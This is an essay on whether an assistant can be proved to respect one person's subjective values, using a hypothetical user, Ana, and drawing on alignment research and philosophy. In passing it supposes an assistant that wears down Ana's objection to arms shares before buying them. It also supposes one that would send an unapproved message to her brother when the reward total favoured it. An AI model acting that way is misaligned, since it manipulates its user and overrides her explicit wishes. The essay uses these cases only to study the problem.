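# What could count as proof that a system respects a person's subjective values

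## What would have to be proved

Value alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Some researchers want evidence that a system will go on doing so, and the strongest evidence would be a proof. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has argued for AI that is "provably beneficial". Such a proof faces a particular difficulty when the values belong to one person and are subjective. A subjective value is something that matters to a person because of their own attitudes, and would not matter to them in the same way if those attitudes were different.

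Ana, a hypothetical user, has an assistant program that manages her calendar, mail and savings. She wants her evenings after six free for her children, no shares in arms makers, and no message sent to her estranged brother unless the assistant asks her first. Plenty of people would want none of this. Some would be content to hold arms shares, and some would be glad of a program that remembered their brother's birthday. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes what a person wants from their interests, meaning what is good for them "objectively speaking", such as health, shelter and security. Ana needs shelter whatever her opinions are, but the arms shares trouble her only because she objects to them.

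Suppose the company that sells the assistant announces a proof that it respects Ana's values. Nobody could check that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify whose values count, as of what date, in which situations, what respect requires, or how sure one has to be.

### Five things the claim must fix

"Whose" refers to Ana, so the proof has to be about her. Developers commonly train systems on the pooled judgements of many people, and a result about the average user would not be enough. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on personalised AI, proposes a measure of how accurately a system represents the way one person reasons, and argues that such a measure makes alignment claims about specific individuals testable. Proof that a system respects Ana's values is also of limited use to other people, such as a brother who longs to hear from her or an employer who wants her on a call at seven.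 If she wished her brother harm, an assistant could respect her values perfectly and still do wrong.

A proof would also have to specify the date of the values it covers, because Ana's may change as her children grow up or if she and her brother make peace. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that the target has to be settled in advance, because people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" once they have seen it. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The AI did what its makers wanted, given their intentions and knowledge at the time. If transformers later caused grave harm, anyone judging by outcomes would relabel the AI as misaligned. Likewise, if Ana's arms-free fund does badly and she decides in hindsight that returns mattered most, that does not show that the assistant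 failed her in March. But a proof about Ana's values in March may be of little use in October. The assistant can also change the target itself, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". A program that told her every morning what the arms sector had earned might wear down her objection and then buy the shares with her approval.

The range of situations the claim covers matters as much. A claim about ordinary weeks is far weaker than a claim about every message that could arrive, including one from a hospital where Ana's brother is a patient. Some situations depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Suppose the assistant buys shares in a maker of farm drones, and a year later the firm signs a contract with an army. Did the assistant go against Ana's values when it bought the shares, when the firm signed the contract, when the news came out, or not at all? The claim has to include an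 answer, or at least specify what the assistant could be expected to know.

"Respect" has at least three senses, which can easily call for different actions. It might mean obeying, so that the assistant does whatever Ana tells it. Gabriel illustrates the trouble with literal obedience through King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but not what he wanted. Ana, angry at midnight, might order the assistant to write to her brother at once. An obedient program would count this as having asked her and send the message.

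Respect might also mean promoting Ana's values, that is, bringing about as much of what she values as possible. Or it might mean not violating them, so that the system never acts against what she values, even where doing so would bring about more of it in the end. Pettit's *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy* (2001) takes this contrast from Robert Nozick and applies it to ethical principles, which some people treat as goals to promote and others as constraints to respect. His earlier paper, *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), uses pacifism as an example. Someone who treats non-violence as a constraint will not fight, while someone who treats it as a goal may wage a war to end all wars. Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

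Ana's assistant could face the same choice. If one meeting at seven tonight would free her next five evenings, an assistant that promotes her free evenings would book it, while one that may not violate them would refuse. Or the assistant could buy a few shares in an arms company to vote against the company's plans at the annual meeting, which might serve her cause but might also appall her. In everyday speech, respecting someone's values is closest to not violating them, which means acting within what those values permit. This is also the least demanding sense in one way, since an assistant that Ana has switched off meets it by doing nothing. Anyone who proves non-violation will usually want to show separately that the system is useful.

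The certainty required depends on how bad a failure would be. Ana might accept a small error rate for her calendar, since she can move a meeting, but none for letters to her brother, since she can't unsend them. Small error rates also add up. An assistant that takes 200 actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong will make about seven mistakes a year.

### Preferences, values and written rules

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They began scoring papers on whether they defined the term only after a first pass, because they had assumed that papers on value alignment would engage with human values. Their sample is somewhat biased towards their finding, since they drew it from papers that cite four influential works on training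 systems with human feedback, which uses preference data.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y" and calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. Ana prefers dinner at home to a call at seven. She also prefers tea to coffee, but that preference need not reflect any value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) asks for models of value that can separate love, responsibility and community from tastes, passing fads and addictions, all of which can produce the same sort of ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a system without access to those has little basis for handling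 a new kind of choice.

An experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separates agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. In a case much like Ana's, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One AI advisor recommends the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children. A second also recommends it, but because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. A third recommends the promotion because the money will provide for the children in the long run. The researchers gave 121 people eight dilemmas, with similar advisors based on each person's answers to a values questionnaire. When asked whom they would consult, participants most often picked the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, in 40% of choices. That decision was the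 opposite of the one their questionnaire scores favoured, which may not be the one they would have made, so the figure does not prove that people like advice they disagree with. It does suggest that they look for more than agreement on the answer.

To build or analyse a system, engineers often replace values with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number. In the standard form that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, the worth of a whole history is the sum of the numbers along the way:

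U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s₁ is the situation at the first step, a₁ is what the system does in it, R is the reward function, and T is the last step. Suppose an engineer gives Ana's assistant +1 for each free evening and −100 for an unapproved message to her brother. Whether a message is approved depends on what Ana said earlier, so the description of the present situation has to include a record of past permissions. Otherwise R would give forbidden and allowed messages the same reward. Adding up the rewards also allows trade-offs. If one unapproved message won Ana 101 extra evenings, the total would go up, and the assistant would have reason to send it. A larger penalty would only increase the number of extra evenings needed to outweigh it. Ana may not think that evenings and her brother belong on one scale at all, and a single number can't represent that.

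A specification avoids the scale. It is a written, exact statement of what a system must or must not do. For Ana it might begin like this:

- The assistant creates or accepts no calendar entry that overlaps the hours after 18:00.
- The assistant buys no share in any company on list L.
- The assistant sends nothing to address B unless Ana has approved that message.

These rules can be checked against what a program does, but they are not quite what Ana wanted. The calendar rule keeps her daughter's school play out of her diary because it starts at seven. Somebody has to draw up list L and decide what to do about an index fund with one per cent in missiles. Any rule that relies on her brother's address may fail if he changes it.

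Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification matches what the person wanted. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) phrase these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes the same two questions. The distinction is older than AI safety. NASA tells its engineers to verify a product against its approved requirements, and to validate it under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. An assistant that blocks the school play passes verification but fails validation. Further work on the code won't reveal the fault, because the code does what the rule requires.

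### Proof, tests and testimony

People who say that they have "proved" something about a system may have one of three quite different things in hand.

A deductive proof shows that a statement must be true if the proof's assumptions are true. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) uses the example of a program that sorts lists. Programmers can prove that it will correctly sort every admissible list, rather than relying only on the many lists it has already sorted correctly. For Ana, the equivalent would be a proof that the assistant's code can never send a message to address B without her recorded approval. The first standard for claiming that a system respects a person's values is therefore a formal proof that it meets a written specification.

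The second standard is statistical assurance from tests. Someone draws test cases at random, counts the failures, and concludes with a stated confidence that the chance of failure is below some level, such as at most one breach of the six o'clock rule in a thousand days, with 95% confidence. This conclusion covers days like those in the test, and Ana's next month may not be like them. Agarwal grants that such a bound is useful but doesn't call it a certificate, reserving that word for guarantees that hold necessarily. In a wider sense, a certificate is any finite piece of evidence, checkable by others, that a stated claim about a system holds. A statistical bound can have a certificate in this sense if the claim is about the bound.

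The third standard is testimony from the person concerned, such as Ana saying after a month that the assistant does right by her. She has an authority that no engineer has, because the values are hers, and she would spot the missing school play at once. But she can speak only for what she has noticed, which excludes any message she never saw. People may also like a system without trusting it to act for them. When Park and colleagues asked which advisor, if any, participants would use for new tasks, 12% of choices were "none" where the advisor would only be consulted and 38% where it would act on the person's behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but participants often chose "none" even though every advisor matched their measured values in at least one respect.

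### Whether anyone can write the target down

The formal standard needs a specification, and researchers disagree about whether values can be written into one. In *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026), the Stanford researcher Brando Miranda is hopeful that they can, at least in principle and in a rich enough language. Miranda starts from mathematics, using the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof and a very short statement. Once somebody has written both in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the machine checks the proof, and a human only has to check that the statement is the intended one. Miranda would extend this division of labour well beyond mathematics, including to love, and does not see "a principled reason to exempt feelings, values, or relationships from formalization". Miranda also cautions that a wrong statement with a valid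 proof is worse than no proof, and that knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one".

Agarwal had written the opposite a month earlier: "No formal target exists." Agarwal argues that to certify a medical device or an aircraft control system, engineers need a defined target, a way to compute how far the system falls from it, and a justified limit on that distance. Alignment has no such target, so the error cannot be measured and a phrase such as "99% aligned" has no meaning. Agarwal calls this gap structural and does not expect further research to fill it, because aligned behaviour depends on human values and intent, "which resist complete formalization".

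Agarwal and Miranda differ partly in scope. Agarwal is writing about a target for alignment in general, and Miranda about whether what somebody means can be expressed at all. Ana's rule about her brother is much narrower than either, and Großmann, who rejects general guarantees of alignment, accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. But Agarwal and Miranda contradict each other on whether values as such can be stated formally, and neither argues the point at length. Miranda's post does not formalise any values. Agarwal assumes that values resist formalisation, then supposes there is a target anyway and argues that even so no checker could be reliable, fully general and fast at once.

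## Whether subjectivity rules out an objective proof

Agarwal's case against a formal target for alignment depended on whether anyone can write values down. A blunter argument relies only on values being subjective:

- What Ana values depends on her attitudes.
- A proof can only establish facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
- So nobody can prove anything about what Ana values, including that an assistant respects it.

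The claim about Ana is true by the definition of a subjective value. The claim about proof is much less certain.

### Facts about attitudes

In *Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle (2000) examines an argument of the same form: science is objective, consciousness is subjective, so there can be no science of consciousness. He replies that "objective" and "subjective" each have two senses. A claim is epistemically objective if people can settle it independently of the investigator's feelings and attitudes. "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds" is objective in this sense, but "Bill Clinton is a good president" is not. The ontological sense concerns how things exist. Mountains are ontologically objective, while pains and itches are ontologically subjective because they exist only when someone feels them. Neurologists still study what causes pain and how to treat it, and the claim that a drug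 relieved a patient's pain can be false.

Ana and her brother can disagree about whether a dish is delicious without either being mistaken. But "this dish tastes good to Ana" is a claim about Ana. Her brother could hate the dish and still believe she likes it, and he would be mistaken if she had only praised it to be polite.

So the claim about proof is ambiguous. It could mean that a proof must not depend on the attitudes of the people who check it, which is reasonable but does not exclude facts about Ana's attitudes. It could also mean that a proof cannot be about attitudes at all. That would exclude those facts, but the argument gives no reason to believe it.

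Unlike a pain, Ana's objection to arms shares exists even when she isn't experiencing it, such as when she is asleep. Searle's test also gives an odd result when Ana investigates herself, because the answer then depends on the investigator's attitudes. A better test would be whether people with the same evidence should reach the same answer about Ana, whatever their own views on arms shares.

A critic of Searle objects that his examples of epistemic subjectivity, such as whether Clinton was a good president, are judgements of worth, which philosophers call axiological, and have little to do with how people know things. For the critic, epistemic subjectivity means privileged knowledge, the kind people have of their own feelings, which they know directly and privately and which nobody else can correct. If a brain scan suggested that Peter enjoyed apples more than bananas while he felt the opposite,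 his feeling would override the scan. On this view, conscious states are epistemically subjective after all.

The critic has a point about the examples, but "Ana values free evenings" describes Ana rather than judging what free evenings are worth, so a workaholic who thinks they are a waste can accept it. Privileged knowledge is more of a problem, because if only Ana could know what she values, nobody else could check a certificate. But it is more plausible that only Ana could know about a passing sensation than about a value. Her values show over months in what she does, defends and regrets, and she can be wrong about them. She may sincerely believe that her evenings are for her children and spend most of them working. Inferring values from behaviour is also difficult, but weak evidence about what Ana values doesn't mean there is no fact about it.

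### A claim that could be false

Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependence" in 1989 for concepts that, like "red", have a built-in connection with people's reactions. A simple form of the idea is:

x is F if and only if subjects S would respond to x with R in conditions C.

For instance, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal sight in good light. According to Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, philosophers introduced the notion partly to support the intuition that there is a fact of the matter about such things, even though they depend on us. For Ana, the schema might become:

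An act is acceptable to Ana if and only if she would not object to it on considering it in conditions C.

An assistant then respects her values, in the sense of not violating them, if it does only what is acceptable to her. The claim that it does so could be false. If the assistant sends her brother a message she would object to, it has violated her values, even if she never finds out and everyone at the company believes the proof.

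The company still has to fill in the blanks by deciding whether C requires Ana to know that an index fund has one per cent in missiles, whether she has to be rested, and whether mild irritation counts as an objection. In David Lewis's theory of value, for example, what counts as a value depends on what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, points out that without limits on the blanks, any property fits the schema. Even squareness fits if the subjects are imaginary beings who detect squares perfectly. Similarly, without limits on how it imagines Ana, the company could choose a version of her who approves of everything its product does.

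The date is another blank to fill in. Vallentyne calls an account rigid if it fixes the relevant dispositions once and for all, and non-rigid if it lets them vary. Suppose the company uses a rigid account based on Ana's dispositions in March. If the assistant wears down her objection to arms shares and then buys some, it still violates the values that the proof covers. The same assistant would pass on a non-rigid account that uses her dispositions at the time of purchase. Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts are really a form of objectivism, because they use responses only to pick out certain features of acts, and an act has those features whatever anyone later feels about it. A rigid account therefore suits a company that wants a proof, since a specification can mention features such as "sent without asking".

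Crispin Wright developed a test for whether people's judgements settle such facts or merely report them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* introduces his question through Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly those acts that are pious. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, and Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Wright first changes the schema to avoid a problem about chameleons. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its colour someone has to turn on the light, and then it turns green. Wright therefore puts the conditions at the front:

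If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.

A surprise party for Ana raises the same problem as the chameleon. She might love one, but an assistant that describes the party to her to find out whether she would mind spoils it. Wright's version avoids this problem by covering only cases in which the conditions actually hold. It therefore leaves out every case in which nobody asks Ana, and an assistant that takes 200 actions a day will not ask about most of them.

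Wright then sets four conditions that the equation must meet if the judgements are to settle the facts:

- It must be a priori, meaning that anyone who understands the concept can see that the equation holds without experiments. Colour passes. Shape fails, because a ruler can overrule the eye and only experience shows that the two usually agree.
- The conditions C must be substantial. "In daylight, with normal eyesight, paying attention" is substantial, while "in whatever conditions make people right" is trivial.
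- The conditions must be independent of the facts that the judgements are supposed to settle. One person judging a shape has to look from several sides, which assumes that the thing keeps its shape in the meantime.
- There must be no better explanation of why the judgements match the facts. Wright calls this the extremal condition. People are right when they judge that they are in pain, but only because pain is hard to miss. Their judging does not create it.

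Ana's judgements about her own values most resemble Wright's example of intention. Someone who judges that she intends to go shopping is normally right if she understands the concept, pays attention and is not deceiving herself. But people can deceive themselves in endless ways, so "not deceiving herself" comes close to meaning "not affected by anything that would make her wrong", which makes the claim trivial. Wright therefore drops this condition and instead presumes that there is no self-deception. People accept what others say about their own intentions unless they have evidence against it, such as a clash between what someone says and what she does. Likewise, we could accept what Ana says she values until her conduct gives good reason to doubt it.

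Wright does not think that moral judgements pass the test. His example is whether a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. Only a morally suitable judge's opinion would count, and deciding who is suitable takes moral knowledge. A company could make a similar mistake by defining acceptable acts as those Ana would accept if she were judging properly. Unless it spells out what judging properly involves, it can dismiss any complaint by saying that she judged improperly.

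Whether Ana's values meet the extremal condition is debatable. Her judgement may make it true that she values her evenings, or she may have valued them already and noticed. A certificate can leave this open, because it requires her judgements in conditions C to match her values, and they can match in either case. But if she only notices her values, she can also fail to notice them, so the match needs testing.

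### Whatever seems right to Ana

Someone might still object that if Ana is the authority on her values, she can never be wrong about them, and then there is nothing to be right about either. The best-known version of this thought is in section 258 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain sensation returns. Nobody else could understand the sign, and the diarist defines it only by concentrating on the sensation while writing. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and concludes that we can't talk about correctness here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, a factual claim must get its meaning from one source and its truth from another. If the diarist means by "S" whatever she is feeling now, "this is S" cannot be false and is at best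 a definition.

Ana would be in a similar position if "acceptable to me" meant whatever she felt like accepting at the moment. The assistant could still go wrong, because it acts before she reacts and may do something she rejects. But the company would have proved only that the assistant predicts her moods, which is hardly respect for her values.

Wittgenstein was writing about a language that nobody else could understand even in principle, but Ana states her values in ordinary words such as "evening", "arms maker" and "ask me first". If she approves a call at seven because she misread the time, she is wrong by her own standard, and anyone can point out the mistake. The conditions in Wright's equation also leave room for error. Whether something is red depends on how it looks to people, but someone who is colour-blind or looking in bad light can still be wrong about it. Similarly, if C requires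 Ana to be calm, her angry order at midnight does not settle what she values.

### Values that form when someone asks

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, gives a different reason to doubt that there is a fact about a person's values for a system to match. He describes a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like those pitches, because people construct them when someone asks.

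His main evidence is an effect called preference reversal. In one experiment, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered pairs of bets like this one:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People chose each about equally often, but when the researchers asked for minimum selling prices, the long shot got the higher price about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit such results. They tried special incentives and had economists run the study, in case people were behaving differently because the experimenters were psychologists. People still chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the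 long shot.

The effect also occurs outside gambling. When Julie Irwin, Slovic and others asked people about cleaner air and an upgraded computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. If Ana would choose the arms-free fund but demand more money to give up the ordinary one, the company could find either preference by choosing which question to ask, so she would learn little from a proof that the assistant follows her preference.

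Slovic limits his conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. An index fund may well qualify, but Ana has probably known for years that she does not want surprise messages going to her brother. Researchers also eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *The Synthesis of Preference* suggests that many real-world preferences are stable, and that carefully engineered laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people construct their preferences.

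"Constructed" is ambiguous. *Values and preferences* (2011) distinguishes preferences that change with the context from preferences that people calculate when they choose. Calculation alone doesn't prevent a proof. Few people have memorized the product of 17 and 24, but it is 408 before they work it out. Similarly, Ana might work out what she thinks of a fund from things she already cares about, and reach the same answer on Monday as on Friday. Preferences that change with the context are a more serious problem, because the claim then has to specify a context, and the company needs a reason for choosing it over others.

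Sometimes, though, there may be no answer until Ana gives one. Hindriks discusses similar cases in social life, such as a game in which a team scores a goal if and only if the referee calls it. The referee's call creates the score, but the score is still a fact that a newspaper can misreport. Hindriks also argues that US Supreme Court rulings can settle whether a law is constitutional when this was previously indeterminate. His theory is about groups and institutions, but one person's decisions could work the same way. The assistant has no answer to match on farm drones until Ana rules on them. A proof could cover her past rulings and require the assistant to ask about anything they leave open.

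### Options that Ana cannot rank

Asking people what they prefer may not produce a ranking either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferential gaps, in which a person prefers neither of two options but does not find them equal. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish a gap from indifference. If Ana were exactly indifferent between a job in the city and one in the country, an extra £100 a year in the city should make her prefer the city job, so if she still has no preference, she was not indifferent.

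The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. According to *Parity and Comparability*, she also holds that vagueness in the comparison does not explain this. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that her argument for comparability relies on vagueness in the phrase "is comparable with".

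A New Statesman article argues that even full knowledge of our values might not help, because AI normally treats values as quantities, and no common unit measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn. If algorithms couldn't capture our values even approximately, no amount of knowledge would let anyone build an AI faithful to them. But the lack of a common unit doesn't show that algorithms can't capture values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes values that can't be measured on a common scale from values that can't even be ranked, and a rule against unapproved messages requires neither measuring nor ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list formal alternatives to a single number, such as a separate score for each value or a range.

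One can also build the gaps into the standard of proof. Let V be the set of all admissible completions of Ana's values, which are ways of filling in the open questions that agree with everything she has settled. The rule is then:

The assistant may do act a only if every completion v in V permits a.

Suppose Ana has ruled out arms makers but never considered funds that hold a few of their shares. If her values are completed strictly, such funds are forbidden, and if they are completed leniently, the funds are allowed. Leaving her money in cash passes on both completions, and buying a missile maker fails on both. Buying the fund passes on only one, so the assistant is not permitted to buy it. No fact about the fund is needed to reach this verdict. Vallentyne describes a similar structure for disagreements between people: acts that everyone approves of are permissible, acts that everyone disapproves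 of are impermissible, and the rest are neither. He thinks a limited middle category is not a serious problem for the account, but that one that is too large would make it implausible.

In Ana's case, every possible act can fall in the middle, acceptable on some completions and not on others. Suppose a hospital writes that her brother is dying and wants a word from her while she is on a ten-hour flight. Sending nothing would be unforgivable on one completion, and sending anything she had not approved would be unforgivable on another, so no act passes, including doing nothing. The company could avoid this by calling one of the completions inadmissible, but it would need a justification. A shorter list of completions lets more acts pass, and the proof cannot show that the list is right.

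The rule also handles parity badly. Every completed ranking puts the city job above the country job, below it or level with it, so "One of these jobs is at least as good as the other" is true on every completion. A checker would therefore certify it, but for Chang it is false if the jobs are on a par. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang argues that an arbitrary decision can resolve a vague case but not a hard one. Stipulating how few hairs make a man bald leaves nothing of substance to settle about a borderline case, whereas if Ana tosses a coin to choose a job, how the jobs compare is still an open question. The rule works better for permissions than for rankings, since every completion can permit both jobs.

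The assistant may have permission to take either job on Ana's behalf, but that does not mean it should. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, Chang says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts value. She proposes that AI systems recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, who can then commit to an option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that a good assistant would help someone make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. Both proposals require the assistant to notice that a choice is hard. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Wang argues that the design of agents that optimise several objectives at once prevents them from identifying incommensurable options.

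Even an assistant that noticed would have to be careful how it asked. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent: if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps make those preferences and must do so without dominating the patient. Ana might give one answer when asked to choose between two funds and the opposite answer when asked to price them. A proof that the assistant always asks would also have to cover how it words the question.

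## What a machine-checked proof shows about a person's values

Of everything Ana wants from her assistant, free evenings are the easiest to put into an exact rule. Her specification already has a line for them: the assistant creates or accepts no calendar entry that overlaps the hours after 18:00. To turn this into a theorem, an engineer first has to define a calendar. Suppose a calendar C is a list of entries, and each entry e records a date, a start, an end and who added it. Starts and ends are in minutes after midnight, so 18:00 is 1080, and no entry runs past midnight. The rule becomes:

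Free(C): for every entry e in C that the assistant added, end(e) ≤ 1080.

The assistant uses a language model to read Ana's mail and propose entries, but the engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the language model. A few lines of ordinary code, called "step", can stand between it and the calendar. They take the current calendar C and a proposed entry p, add p if end(p) ≤ 1080, and otherwise leave the calendar alone. If the assistant has no other way to change the calendar, it is enough to prove two statements:

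- Free holds for the empty calendar.
- For every calendar C and every proposal p, if Free(C) holds, then Free(step(C, p)) holds.

The assistant therefore never breaks the rule, whatever proposals arrive and in whatever order. The proof is by induction. An empty calendar contains nothing that could break the rule. If step rejects p, the calendar doesn't change. If step adds p, the old entries satisfy the rule by assumption, and p satisfies it because it passed the test.

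A proof checker is a program that reads the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), describes it as a small, verified piece of code that an invalid proof has virtually no chance of getting past. Checking a given proof is routine, even though no general method can decide for every program whether it obeys such a rule. A checked proof also covers proposals that nobody thought to test. But the check does not depend on what the names mean. If the engineer renamed the entries "crates" and their ends "weights", the same proof would show that a loading crane never adds a crate of more than 1,080 kilograms.

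### Keeping the rule and wronging Ana

A client asks Ana for a call at seven in the evening. The assistant offers seven in the morning instead, the client agrees, and Ana is on the phone during her children's breakfast. The entry ends at minute 450, so the theorem holds, but the rule doesn't fully match Ana's reason for wanting it. She wanted time with her children, and the rule protects only some of that time. It also puts the rest at greater risk, because calls that can't happen in the evening have to move to another time.

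The same link fails in the opposite direction with the school play. The play ends at minute 1260, so the assistant follows the rule and declines the invitation, even though Ana's reason for the rule favours accepting it.

In a third case, the rule is exactly what Ana wants, but the calendar records the wrong time. A client in New York proposes a call at 14:00, meaning his own time, which is 19:00 for her. The calendar software drops the time zone and records a call that ends at 14:30, or minute 870. The theorem still holds for the recorded time, but the actual call comes during Ana's dinner.

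An engineer could fix all of this by blocking the early morning, exempting entries labeled "family", and storing time zones. Proving that the system follows the new rule would be nearly as easy as before. But much would then depend on the label, and the proof would not show that every entry labeled "family" is a family event. Either the language model or the sender would assign the label, and both can get it wrong.

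### Program, model and world

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave a general account of such failures in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). On 5 October 1960, the radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

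Smith separates the program, the model and the world. A model is a simplified description that keeps some features of the world and ignores others. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model in which traffic contains a lot of iron, so cyclists wait at them for a long time. Engineers write both the program and its specification in the terms of the model. A proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but it doesn't check the model they share against the world. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The model used at Thule left out the moon, so a specification written in its terms would have left it out too.

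Ana's calendar left out time zones in the same way. Testing the assistant on thousands of simulated calendars would not have helped, because they would have left out time zones too. Smith makes this point about war games and battlefield simulations, and concludes that a proof can add to experience in real use but can't replace it.

He also shows that a specification can go wrong even when it hardly depends on the physical world. Someone wants a program that factors numbers, and specifies that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The program is proved to meet this specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. After the person rules out 1, the next version returns −1 and −14. The task involves no physical event such as a moonrise, so the fault must be a mismatch between the specification and what the person meant, as it was with the school play.

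Smith asks, "If being correct means doing what was intended, whose intent matters?" In his example, the people want peace, which the President takes to require a strong defence, which the Defense Department takes to require nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes code that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. Ana's case is similar, with fewer steps. She wants time with her children, a product team calls this "protecting personal hours", and an engineer types 1080. The theorem is about the engineer's number. If the company claims to respect Ana's values, her intention is the one that matters, so somebody has to compare the number with it.

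The moon and the number 14 don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so a proof about a radar or a refrigerator could have the same gaps. Subjectivity affects who can spot a mistake. Any engineer can find out that the moon reflects radar. But many parents would happily take a 7 a.m. call to keep the evening clear, and an engineer who doesn't know Ana can't tell that she isn't one of them.

### An informal step that no proof removes

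Before Smith, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. They claimed that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, and use the result, and that nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also objected on logical grounds that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal.

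They also noticed that developers rarely derive the program and the specification independently. Suppose Ana's company can't complete its proof because the code accepts calls that end at 18:05. The company can correct the code or change 1080 to 1085 in the specification, and the checker will accept the proof in either case.

The journal printed a batch of replies that November, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. In one of them Maurer, who believed in verification, conceded the logical point and built on it. In effect he separated verification from validation, and held that a proof can establish only the first, since "we have no way of proving what users want". A case for a piece of software therefore needs both a formal step and an informal one. Engineers can set out the evidence for both in an assurance argument. Maurer expected the remaining bugs in verified programs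 to resemble a union's work-to-rule, in which employees slow work down by obeying every regulation. His example was a program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't, and Ana's breakfast call is the same kind of bug.

Another letter writer, Richard Hill, thought that errors in specifications were the much more serious problem, and cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. They spent 40% of their maintenance time on enhancements for users and 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures only partly support him, because some of those users had presumably changed their minds or thought of something new, in which case the original specification was right when it was written.

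Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, answered a thirty-year-old complaint that nobody can read verifications. They argue that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and that computers are good at checking whether a text follows formal rules. They also point out that in any logical system there is no upper limit on how much longer the shortest proof can be than the statement it proves. A person can therefore inspect a short specification and leave a very long proof for the machine to check.

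This is a good answer for a rule as short as Ana's, but a weaker one for everything she values, because long specifications are also hard to inspect. De Millo and colleagues mention that the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates to compute its payroll, and say that the specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves. Ana's exceptions for school plays, hospital letters and index funds could easily multiply in the same way.

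### Putting the world into the proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to bring more of the world within reach of a proof. Their scheme has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

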